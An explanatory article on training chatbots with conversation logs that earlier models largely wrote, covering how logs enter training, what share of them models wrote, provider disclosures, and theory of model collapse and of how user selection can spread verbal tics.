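# Training language models on conversation logs that earlier models largely wrote

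## What conversation logs contain and how they enter training

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The company behind the chatbot can store each exchange as a conversation log, which contains the user's messages, the model's replies, and any signals the user left, such as a rating or a request to regenerate an answer. Developers train later models on these logs. A chatbot usually writes much more than its user, so the later models learn partly from their predecessors' text.

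When this repeats, researchers call it a self-consuming loop, in which each generation learns partly from text that earlier generations wrote. A generation is one round of the loop, in which a developer trains a model, deploys it, logs its conversations and trains a successor. One worry is that models might say a narrower range of things with each round. Another is that their quirks, meaning distinctive habits such as a favourite word, a format or a tendency to flatter, might grow. How serious either worry is depends a good deal on how the developer uses logged replies to train the new model.

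*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical stages of building a chatbot. Developers first pre-train the model on a huge body of text, which teaches it to predict the next token. They then fine-tune it on example conversations so that it behaves like an assistant. An optional last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, shifts it toward replies that people prefer. Logs could be used at any stage, but they suit the last two best because they are already conversations and often include the user's judgment of a reply.

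### Four routes from a log to the next model

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 models and privately note their thoughts at each message. One participant, a beginner on a small budget, wanted to learn to play music and asked whether a month would be enough for classical and jazz. The model said in about 230 words that it would not, laid out a longer timeline and asked whether the user would accept starting with easier songs. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on this conversation.

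The most direct route is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given example replies. The developer copies the 230-word answer as a target. For each token of that answer, training raises the probability that the new model assigns to it, given everything that came before. In symbols, training minimises

−Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gives it, and mₜ is a switch. Where the switch is 1, the model learns to produce the token. Where it is 0, the model only reads the token, as context for what follows. Developers commonly set it to 1 on the chatbot's replies and 0 on the user's messages.

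Under that convention, the new model learns to reproduce only model-written text, however much of the log the user wrote. The training targets have the same mix of user and model text as the log only if the developer treats the log like an ordinary document, as in pre-training, and computes the loss on every token.

Developers can soften this in two ways. They can select outputs, keeping some for training and dropping others. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did this in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, where they picked 39,000 conversations by user votes for a fine-tuning run. Developers can also have people change the responses the model is trained to produce. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers judge a subset of chats and suggest better responses, which the company uses to improve its models. Google does not specify whether reviewers write these responses from scratch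 or correct Gemini's draft. Correcting a draft, called post-editing, can leave much of the machine's wording in place.

Preference training needs two replies to the same prompt and a judgement about which is better. A log holds such a pair when a user regenerates an answer, or when the interface shows two answers side by side. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected pairs in the second way: two anonymous models with web search answered each question, and users could vote. The result was 24,069 conversations with 12,652 votes. A developer can train on pairs of this kind directly, with a loss such as

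−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred reply, y⁻ the rejected one, p₀ a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, β a constant that sets how far the model may drift from that copy, and σ a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The prompt serves only as input. If our beginner had voted between two answers about jazz, both written by a model, that vote would be the only human contribution to the training signal.

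Miroyan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the votes and found that users tended to favour longer answers. Irrelevant citations were associated with user preference almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, and the votes are noisy. When three experts judged 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance.

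On the third route, the developer discards the logged reply, keeps the conversation up to some user message, and has a newer model write a fresh reply. The developer may generate several replies and keep only the best-scored one as a target, which is rejection sampling, or may use the scores for reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues point to the simplest version when they argue that the prompts in their dataset are valuable on their own, since another model can regenerate the answers. The new model learns to produce the fresh reply, with the old history serving only as context.

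Old replies can still do harm as context, because a language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it. Meta has found its models copying habits from logged history. The amount of old model text in that history depends on where the developer cuts the conversation. There is none before the first reply, and Jin and colleagues found that more than 60% of WildChat conversations, and about two thirds of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, consist of one prompt and one reply. Conversations in Jin and colleagues' own dataset are longer, with a median of eight messages, or four exchanges. If each user message had the median 13 tokens and each reply the median 561, the prompt for the fourth reply would contain 52 tokens from the user and 1,683 from the old model, making it about 97% old model text. This is a rough estimate because it combines medians.

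The fourth route is through user signals, which are behaviours in a log that a developer takes as signs of quality, such as a thumbs-up or a continued conversation. The developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores replies as human raters would, to predict these signals. The reward model reads the whole exchange and outputs a number, so it doesn't learn to reproduce any tokens. The chatbot then writes new replies and is trained toward the ones that score well. These replies need not repeat any wording from the logs, but they are shaped by the preferences the reward model learned there. If users happened to reward a quirk, the reward model will also reward it in other people's conversations.

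Such signals can be weak, as our beginner's conversation shows. The user privately noted that each answer had too many bullet points, but the next message accepted the timeline and asked for advice on jazz and classical only, without mentioning formatting. An ordinary log would contain that message but not the complaint. Across the dataset, both satisfied and dissatisfied users overwhelmingly went on to extend the task, and only 2.9% of their messages retried or revised an earlier request. A developer who counts a continued conversation as approval would therefore misclassify many dissatisfied users.

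### How much of a log the model wrote

The share of a chat log's text that models wrote is the average reply length divided by the sum of the average reply and prompt lengths, provided there are as many replies as prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models from 2023. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports 1,498,473 user messages in the English part of the dataset and the same number of replies. Zheng and colleagues give averages of 69.5 tokens per prompt and 214.5 per reply, so the models wrote about 76% of the text. In WildChat, which contains a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the share is lower, at about 60%.

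For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had shared through public links up to October 2025. The model-written share is about 89% overall, ranging from 81% for Claude and Gemini to about 95% for Perplexity, a search-based service where people type short questions.

| Dataset | Tokens per user message | Tokens per reply | Model-written share | Source |
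|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 69.5 | 214.5 | 76% | Zheng and colleagues |
| WildChat, 1 million conversations | 295.6 | 441.3 | 60% | Zhao and colleagues |
| WildChat, 3.2 million conversations | 1,993.3 | 519.7 | 21% | Yan and colleagues |
| ShareChat | 135.0 | 1,115.3 | 89% | Yan and colleagues |
| ThoughtTrace (medians) | 13 | 561 | no exact share | Jin and colleagues |

The third row reverses the pattern. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the expanded WildChat collection, and its analysis stops at September 2024 to avoid most of what it calls non-conversational activity. Automated jobs that send long inputs may well account for the 1,993-token average. Even in the smaller WildChat release, the length of user messages varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 1,609 tokens, more than five times their mean, compared with 411 for replies.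 A minority of people pasting in very long texts raises the average length of user messages, so the model probably wrote more than 60% of a typical WildChat conversation.

None of these collections is a provider's own log. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people went to test and compare models. Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by offering free access through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) warns that it overrepresents power users and probably the technically literate. People who share a link have picked a conversation they think is worth sharing. ThoughtTrace participants were paid and worked in ten-minute windows. Models seem to write about 60% to 90% of the text in ordinary chat, with recent products toward the top of that range because their replies are longer.

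Traffic counts can understate how much of a conversation the model wrote. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, examined 90 days of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models. The models returned a median of 0.111 tokens for every token sent in. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the application resends its standing instructions and the conversation so far each time, and the model's earlier replies count as input. A developer who stored every request as a separate training example would copy the early replies repeatedly.

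Logs from agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools, also contain tool results such as web pages. Neither the user nor the model typed these, so a two-way split between user and model doesn't describe such logs well. SyFI TraceLab, which measured coding agents, counts the replayed context separately. It finds that outputs at each step are short, with a median of 252 tokens for Claude and 184 for Codex, because the agent spreads a full response over about eight tool calls.

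LMSYS-Chat-1M also shows that the replies in a log can come from a model that was itself trained on conversation logs. Nearly half of its conversations, 490,712, are with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. A model trained on those Vicuna replies is therefore at least the third in a chain that includes ChatGPT and Vicuna.

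### Model text in the user's messages

People paste in emails, essays and code for the chatbot to improve, and some of that text originally came from a chatbot. All the shares above count it as written by the user. There seems to be no published measurement of how much user text in conversation logs came from chatbots.

The closest evidence is indirect. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) measured how much of the essays people wrote with a chatbot's help repeated its replies word for word. The average was 47% with a standard chatbot, and 27% and 25% with two versions of the interface that made people unlock the AI's help. If someone gave an average essay from the standard group to a chatbot for feedback, the log would record it as a user message, even though a model had written about half of it. The study does not show how often people do this.

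Machine-written text can also enter the logs as user material in other ways. Google's notice lists imported chats among the things a user shares with Gemini and has a section on data imported from other AI platforms, so user material can include text from another company's model. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have generated and submitted in bulk. The shares in the table are therefore best treated as lower bounds on machine-written text, though nobody can yet estimate how much they understate it.

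### How logs differ from web pages

Much of the wider debate about models learning from models concerns the web, where AI text mixes with human text and there is no reliable way to tell them apart. *RAG Collapse* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how many of the web pages ChatGPT cited in answers to a set of questions were AI-generated. The estimated share rose from 38.9% in January 2026 to 42.7% in June. Those pages are not a random sample of the web, and the classifier's errors affect both estimates.

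Each message in a log is labeled as user or assistant, and many logs also record which model answered, so developers can identify the replies without a classifier. They can leave out every reply, keep only those from a certain model, or turn off the training loss on just the model-written tokens, which they cannot do cleanly with a web crawl. The only model-written text not labeled this way is the pasted text described above. Developers therefore have much more control over a new model's exposure to its predecessor's text than they do with web data.

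Conversation logs also differ from a pure self-consuming loop in their prompts. Such a loop has no outside input after the first round, whereas each round of logging brings in new requests from people with new purposes. Not all of these requests are original. Zhao and colleagues found one prompt for circumventing a model's safeguards 3,903 times in WildChat, from only 211 users, and many such prompts were exact copies of texts that circulated online. Still, even copied prompts come from outside the loop, although the model writes the answers, and what users ask determines which of the model's behaviors appear in the log.

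### What providers disclose

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six companies appeared to use chats for training by default. Three of them confirm the practice in their current terms, though their controls differ.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Even for those who have, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release the entire conversation for training. Business customers are outside the arrangement by default. Google trains on Gemini chats when a setting called "Keep activity" is on, and the material it collects includes the model's own output and its thinking steps. Anthropic now asks consumers to choose: its 2025 update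 to the consumer terms|

 gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to decide. Where a user agrees, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* specifies that the material may include the whole related conversation, which means Claude's replies as well as the user's words.

The companies disclose very little about how they train on logs. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from users as part of one of the company's three main sources, and adds that the company increasingly trains on synthetic data, some of which its own models generate. Google mentions its reviewers' suggested responses. None of these pages explains whether logged replies serve as targets, as rejected alternatives, as context or only as material for a reward model. King and colleagues likewise found that the policies often lacked essential information. An outsider can therefore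 establish that logs enter training but not by which of these four routes, and the effect of earlier models' replies on the new model depends on the route.

### Terms for the loop's variants

Researchers who study what happens when models train on earlier models' output have to set several conditions, and their results depend on those conditions. They mostly look for model collapse, a progressive loss of quality or variety over generations of such models. Some count any measurable loss of variety as collapse, while others reserve the term for errors that grow without limit, so two papers can disagree about whether collapse occurs while describing much the same behaviour.

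A central condition is whether each generation's output replaces the older data or is added to it. Under replacement, the original human text is gone after one round. Under accumulation, the human text stays in the pool, but its share shrinks. If the original data and each round's output are equal in size, human text makes up 1/(t + 1) of the pool after t rounds, which is half after one round and a tenth after nine.

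A real provider probably falls somewhere in between, partly for legal reasons. Anthropic may keep de-identified copies of chats that users allow it to train on in its training pipelines for up to five years. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, though it can keep chats that reviewers have seen for up to three years. Under rules like these, old logs are removed as new ones arrive, while the older web text and books used in pre-training can stay.

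Researchers also choose where each generation starts. If they restart from the same base model each time, a habit can pass on only through the data. If they continue from the previous generation's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, a habit can persist even when the new data contain no trace of it, and deleting data does not remove it. When a user withdraws permission from Anthropic to train on their chats, the company leaves those chats out of future training, but this does not change the models it has already trained.

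Fresh data is text written by humans rather than by an earlier model in the loop. Researchers who study the loop often add it to the training targets and measure how much it helps. A conversation log has plenty of fresh data in the user's messages, but in the usual form of supervised fine-tuning, the model reads those messages as context and isn't trained to produce them. A log that is 40% human-written by token count may therefore add no human text to the targets.

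## Theory of training on unselected model output

Suppose a developer trains each new model only on its predecessor's logged replies, without filtering or correcting them, and each model matches its training data as closely as possible. The models would still lose variety. A finite log contains only a sample of what the old model could have written, and the new model can match only that sample. The next log is a sample of the new model's replies, so the omissions accumulate.

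### The Gaussian case

The simplest version of this argument replaces text with a single number. Imagine that replies differ only in how formal they are, and that formality follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The variance stands for variety. The old model writes n replies with formality x₁, …, xₙ, and the new model is the normal distribution that fits them best. Its mean is the sample mean x̄, and its variance is

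v = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

To find what v is on average, rewrite the sum in terms of the true mean:

Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right averages nσ². The sample mean misses μ by a squared distance of σ²/n on average, so the second term averages σ². Dividing the difference by n gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/n)σ². The fit comes out too narrow because it measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sampled values than μ does. The next generation loses the same fraction again, so after t generations

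E[vₜ] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ²

With n = 100 replies per generation, about 61% of the variance remains after 50 generations and 37% after 100. With n = 10,000, 99% remains after 100 generations.

The models also drift as they narrow, because each generation's mean differs slightly from the previous one. On average, the squared distance from the original mean equals the variance lost. If a thousand developers ran this loop independently, their models' combined replies would be about as varied as the originals, but each model would cover only its own narrow region.

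The exact factor depends on the fitting rule. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians often do, keeps the expected variance constant. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) analysed that version in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* and proved that the expected standard deviation still shrinks towards zero, more slowly for larger n. The expected variance stays constant only because it reaches very high values in a few runs. In a typical run with n = 100, the variance falls to roughly 36% of its starting value after 100 generations.

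### Rare phrases

Words behave similarly, except that they can disappear completely. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, reduce a language model to a table of probabilities. For each context (the text so far), the probability of a next token is the fraction of times that token followed the context in the training data.

The same calculation applies to whole phrases. If a phrase appears in a reply with probability p, a sample of n replies has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of not containing it. For example, if the old model would use an idiom in one reply out of 10,000, a log of 10,000 replies has a 37% chance of not containing it. If the idiom is missing, the new model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later log contains it unless it comes in through text from outside the loop.

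Seddik and colleagues measure variety by the sum of the squared probabilities. One minus that sum is the chance that two draws from the model differ. Their result implies that this chance is multiplied by exactly 1 − 1/n each generation on average, as in the Gaussian case. Eventually only one token is left for each context. The chance that a given token is the one left equals its original probability, so a word that people used 2% of the time has a 2% chance of becoming the only one. The expected wait is at least of order n generations and provably at most of order n², though simulations suggest it is closer to n.

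Whether that is fast or slow depends on what n stands for. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which argues against the more alarming accounts of model collapse, takes n to be the size of all public text, about a quadrillion tokens. Developers could then train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But Seddik and colleagues count samples separately for each context, and with very many contexts that number can be small. Their reading suits logs better, because some requests are much rarer than others. Users often ask for cover letters but very rarely for advice on repairing a harmonium, so the log holds few replies from which to learn the range of possible harmonium answers. Total collapse is also a very late stage, and the idiom above could vanish long before it, in the first round.

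Unlike a table, a real neural network shares what it learns between similar contexts and never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. But a phrase with a tiny probability will still rarely appear in the next log.

### Error under replacement and accumulation

The examples so far measure variety. A linear-regression model can also be used to track error, and its input makes it a little more like a conversation. *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) derived formulas for how regression models degrade when they train on their own output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) used the same framework to compare replacement with accumulation.

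Each example pairs an input x, a list of d numbers, with an output y = x·w* + noise, where the noise has variance σ². The true weights w* represent how people would answer. The first model estimates w* from n human examples. It then generates new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the second model learns from these outputs.

Under replacement, each estimate equals the previous one plus a new random error. These errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. After t generations

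error = t × σ²d / (n − d − 1)

Under accumulation, the pool contains t batches with identical inputs, and the fitted weights are the average of what each batch would give by itself. The newest batch gives the previous estimate plus a new error eₜ. The average is therefore

ŵₜ = [(t − 1)ŵₜ₋₁ + (ŵₜ₋₁ + eₜ)] / t = ŵₜ₋₁ + eₜ/t

Each new error now counts for only 1/t of its size, or 1/t² once squared. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645, so

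error ≤ (π²/6) × σ²d / (n − d − 1)

After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the first model's error by 100, and accumulation by about 1.63.

Accumulation's advantage over replacement comes only partly from using more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which the developer discards all older data but has the newest model, at generation t, write t times as much. The error then grows roughly with the logarithm of t, reaching about five times its starting value after 100 generations. This is far slower than under plain replacement, but the error still has no upper limit.

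Although the error is bounded, the model after 100 rounds is worse than the first one, even though the pool is 100 times its original size. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, find the same π²/6 when the task is to estimate an average, and note that using only the first round's data would give a better estimate. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, compare the situation to bootstrapping, a statistical method that resamples one dataset many times without adding information to it.

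### How much human text keeps the loop stable

Bertrand and colleagues study a developer who keeps a fixed set of human data and, in each round, adds λ times as much output from the latest model. Training continues from the previous weights. They call the loop stable if small deviations from the best achievable model die out over the rounds. Provided that the first model starts out close enough to the best one, the loop is stable when

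λ (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the best model the architecture allows and the real data. The constant α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values, and L measures how much that sharpness varies from one data point to another. If the architecture could represent human data perfectly, ε would be zero and the condition would reduce to λ < 1/2, so more than two thirds of the training data must be human. The human share must be larger if the architecture is less capable.

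This condition guarantees stability, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a loop can be stable without meeting it. For example, Bertrand and colleagues trained an image model on half real and half generated pictures, so that λ was 1, and its quality stayed similar to that of a model trained on real pictures alone.

The outlook improves if new human text arrives in every round. Let q be the share of each round's data that the previous model wrote. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, work with token probabilities, as Seddik and colleagues do, and find that with n samples per round the expected error settles at

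R = R₀ / (1 − (1 − 1/n) q²)

where R₀ is the error of the first model. For large n, the final error is about 1.3 times R₀ when half the text is model-written and 5.3 times when 90% is. With no fresh human text at all, it is n times R₀. These figures assume that every round has the same amount of data. If the amount keeps growing, any steady share of fresh human text eventually brings the error to zero.

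He and colleagues show that the old model's output can be useful to a developer who collects new human data each round but can't keep the old data, for example because of privacy law. When the task is to estimate a simple average and there are equal amounts of human and model data, pooling the two reduces the long-run error to about 67% of the error from the newest human batch alone. The best weight on the human data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which lowers the error to about 62%. The model's output helps because it retains some information from human data that the developer has since deleted. The case is realistic because chat providers also delete old logs on a schedule, although an average is much simpler to learn than how to answer a question.

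### When a small synthetic share limits gains from scale

A much gloomier result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They look at a single training run on a mixture of human and synthetic data. The inputs come from the same distribution, but the synthetic outputs follow a different rule. Let c² be the average squared gap between the two rules. When data are plentiful, the error is approximately

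σ²d/n + q²c²

More data shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with scale, and that giving synthetic data less weight doesn't help unless the weight is nearly zero.

A synthetic share of 1% eventually stops progress, but only after the error has become very small. If σ² and c² are both 1, the error at that share can't fall below 0.0001, a level the first term reaches only at 10,000 examples per weight. With a half-synthetic mixture, the limit is 0.25, which the first term reaches at four examples per weight.

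The result also depends on the gap staying the same however much data the developer collects. This is true of systematic habits: if the old model opens most of its replies with a compliment, most of a million more logged replies will open with one too. Random estimation errors get smaller when a model is trained on more data, so the formula is a better guide to systematic habits than to random errors.

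### When accumulation fails

The π²/6 result relies on the simple structure of linear regression. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, cite Barzilai and Shamir (2025) for the point that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. Amin and colleagues write that Barzilai and Shamir's main result requires the number of samples to grow with the number of rounds.

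Amin and colleagues also show how accumulation can go wrong. In their example, the model learns a cut-off on a line, such as the temperature above which a person has a fever. In every round, the previous model labels a share q of the new temperatures and the true rule labels the rest. The developer keeps all the data and picks the cut-off that contradicts the fewest labels.

Suppose the first model put its cut-off slightly too high because it had seen no examples in a narrow range just above the true one. Later rounds include examples from that range, but if q is more than a half, most of them carry the old model's wrong label, so the wrong cut-off fits best again. The error can then stop shrinking even though correct labels keep arriving and nobody deletes any data. Amin and colleagues prove that other learning methods, which take the earlier models into account, avoid this problem for any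 amount of contamination if computation is unlimited. In the fever example, a label that contradicts what the old model would have predicted must have come from the true rule.

Averages are less fragile. Amin and colleagues find that the error of a pooled average after t rounds falls in proportion to 1/t as long as q, the model-written share of the data, is at most a half. Above that, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t^(2(1−q)). When 90% of the data is model-written, halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds.

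Zhang and Chen study a different kind of failure, in procedures that first choose which input variables to use and then fit a model to them. Labels from earlier models can make a relevant variable look less important than an irrelevant one. Once the procedure drops that variable, no later fitting can use it. Accumulating data helps only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant variables first, since more data can't correct a ranking that the labels have reversed. Chatbot training has no explicit selection step, so this is at most an analogy for training on conversation logs.

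### Why the results don't contradict each other

Part of the apparent conflict arises because papers define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variance, the loss of rare data, and a change in how performance improves with more data.

One of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' examples is a face-image generator that an earlier team had trained on its own accumulating output. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. That team called the rise in error collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the result as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

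Whether the regression results show collapse also depends on the definition. Under accumulation, error rises but stays bounded, so the model collapses if collapse means any increase in error, but not if it means unlimited growth. Under replacement, error grows without limit, so the model collapses by both of those definitions. It does not collapse by a definition that requires the variance to shrink to zero, because each generation adds new noise of the same size.

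The studies also feed their models different data:

| Data in each round | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest model's output | Variety shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation | Seddik and colleagues |
| Same inputs, newest outputs only | Error grows in proportion to t | Gerstgrasser and colleagues |
| Same inputs, all outputs so far | Error stays within 1.645 times the first model's | Gerstgrasser and colleagues |
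| A fixed human set plus the newest output | Stable if the human share is large enough | Bertrand and colleagues |
| New human text plus the newest output, in growing amounts | Error falls to zero | Bakshi and Chakraborty |
| One run on a mixture with a fixed systematic gap | Error stops falling at about q²c² | Dohmatob and colleagues |

The results on accumulation and strong model collapse appear to conflict most sharply, but they describe different settings. Under accumulation, the error stays bounded even as the human share of the pool shrinks towards zero, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues find that even 1% of synthetic data is harmful. The π²/6 bound applies as the number of rounds grows with a fixed number of examples in each, while the q²c² limit applies as the dataset grows within a single run. If every generation in the accumulation setting had more examples, all the models in the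 chain would make smaller errors and the gap between synthetic and human outputs would close, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues hold that gap fixed.

Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation paper, conclude that runaway error is unlikely when developers pre-train on a growing mixture of web text. They do expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much or how fast. Their assessment concerns pre-training, where developers keep the old web text. Fine-tuning on recent logs can come much closer to replacing the old data.

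### What fresh prompts can and cannot restore

The Gaussian and token examples leave out the fresh prompts that users bring to each round of logging. If x is the prompt and y the model's reply, the variety of the replies has two parts:

Var(y) = Var(E[y | x]) + E[Var(y | x)]

Some of the variety in the logs comes from people asking for different things, and new prompts renew it in every round. The rest is variety among possible answers to the same prompt, which the new model can learn only from the old model's replies.

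The Gaussian derivation also applies to this second part. Fitting a regression with d weights to n logged replies multiplies the variance of answers to a given prompt by an expected factor of 1 − d/n each generation, whether or not the prompts are new. With 100 weights and 10,000 replies, the variance shrinks by an expected 1% per generation, the same rate as when fitting a single Gaussian to 100 samples.

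A developer could easily miss this loss. If a million people ask for a poem about their own pet, the log will contain a million different poems, even if they all have the same rhyme scheme. The developer would see the narrowing only by sending the same prompt many times and comparing the answers.

In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analyze a regression model in which each generation receives new inputs, and the previous model labels them without random variation. If there are at least as many examples as weights, the new model recovers the old one exactly, including its mistakes.

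When there are fewer examples than weights, the new model can recover only part of the old one. Random errors from the first fit fade quickly, so the first few generations can improve the model. After that, it starts to lose real patterns, starting with the weakest. In each generation, a pattern keeps a fraction s/(s + τ) of its strength, where s measures how much the inputs vary in the relevant direction and τ is the number of weights per example, minus one. With twice as many weights as examples, τ = 1, and after ten generations a pattern with s = 25 keeps about 68% of its strength, while one with s = 1 keeps about 0.1%.

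For logs, this suggests that users' prompts determine which of the old model's abilities survive. Abilities that prompts exercise often and in many different ways pass to the next model almost intact, while rarely exercised ones fade. The comparison is loose, since real chatbots pick their words partly at random and so add new noise in every round.

Fresh prompts don't supply human answers. If the developer trains only on replies, and the old model wrote all of them, then q = 1 in the formula from *Strong Model Collapse* and the error can't fall below c², the full gap between how the old model answers and how people would. Collecting more logs only makes the new model a more exact copy of the old one. Bakshi and Chakraborty similarly prove that a single round can't improve the estimate without fresh information from the true distribution.

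Conversations with several turns are a partial exception. When a user corrects a mistake, the model's next reply often repeats the correction, which brings human knowledge into the training targets. But the new model learns to give the right answer after someone has supplied it, not necessarily when someone first asks the question.

Whether a model collapses can also depend on other models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw a network with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from its output. They count a model as collapsed when its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. Over many rounds, every model's error stays under control if each receives information from a stable source, either directly or through other models. A stable source can be a supply of natural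 data or a model that no longer changes, although such a model passes on any errors it has.

A natural source in this network supplies complete samples of what the models are trying to learn. Users who write only prompts are not a natural source of replies, so a developer who fine-tunes each model only on its predecessor's replies has built a closed loop. Adding answers written by people would open the loop but may not prevent collapse. In one of the networks that Wu and colleagues describe, a model learns from both a stable source and a second model that trains only on its own output, and both models collapse. Training on another company's chatbot output could carry the same risk if that chatbot learned mainly from its own output.

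In Amin and colleagues' fever example, fresh inputs arrive in every round, and the previous model answers a share q of them. A log in which human editors rewrite some of the replies has the same structure. If editors leave more than half the replies untouched, training on all the replies equally could preserve the old model's mistakes indefinitely. But Amin and colleagues assume that the learner can't tell who produced each label. A log can record which replies an editor rewrote, so the developer can give those more weight, as He and colleagues recommend for human data in general.

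## Theory of training on output that people select

If a developer trains on every logged reply, what the next model forgets is random. When users instead choose which replies it learns from, well-liked replies become more common with each generation and the others become rarer.

### One round of selection

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the basic theory with image generators in mind. Midjourney offers four pictures per request, the user asks for a larger version of one, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures. A chatbot that shows two answers side by side and asks which is better produces the same kind of record. Each round has three steps:

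1. The model offers K candidate replies to a prompt.
2. The user picks one. Each candidate x has a reward r(x), a number for how much users like it. The probability of picking x is exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K candidates.
3. The next model learns a mixture of fresh data and picks.

If it learns the mixture perfectly, the probability of reply x changes from p(x) to

p′(x) = (1 − η) · p_ref(x) + η · p(x) · H(x)

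Here η is the share of picked model output in the training data, p_ref(x) is how often x occurs in the fresh data, and H(x) is the ratio of x's frequency among the picks to its frequency among the candidates:

H(x) = E[ K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x₂)) + … + exp(r(x_K))) ]

E is the average over the other candidates, x₂ to x_K, that the model might offer alongside x. When H is 1, x is as common among the picks as it was before selection. H is at most K.

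Many logged prompts have only one reply, so the user has nothing to pick from. A developer can still select by keeping only the well-rated replies. If the developer keeps replies of type x with probability k(x), their share of the training data becomes p(x) · k(x) divided by the average of k. When K is very large, the picking formula has the same form with exp(r) in place of k, so the theory covers both cases.

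### How a verbal tic spreads

Suppose a chatbot opens 10% of its replies with "Great question!" and users choose between two candidates. When only one of the two has this opening, it wins 60% of the time. Let p be the share of replies with the tic. Both candidates have it with probability p², in which case the pick has it too. Exactly one has it with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the pick has it 60% of the time. Without fresh data, the next model's share is

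p′ = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.2p²

The share rises from 10% to 11.8% and then to 13.9%. It passes half at the twelfth generation and 90% at the twenty-second. A developer who compared only the first two models would see a change of less than two percentage points.

Suppose a fraction η of each training set is model-written and the rest is fresh replies by people who never use this opening. The tic's share then goes from p to η(1.2p − 0.2p²) in the next generation. While the tic is rare, the squared term is negligible and the share is multiplied by about 1.2η each generation, so the tic dies out if fresh replies make up more than one sixth of the mix. With less fresh text, the share settles at p = 6 − 5/η. If one tenth of the mix is fresh, that is about 44%, and the tic also spreads more slowly, reaching about 21% after 14 generations, compared with 62% without fresh data.

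People sometimes write "Great question!", so fresh replies may contain the tic too. The last column of this table shows the case where 10% of them do.

| Fresh share of the mix | Tic's final share if fresh replies never have it | Tic's final share if 10% of fresh replies have it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 74% | 77% |
| 10% | 44% | 55% |
| 20% | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 0% | 12% |

The fresh text must consist of replies, since users' messages are usually not training targets.

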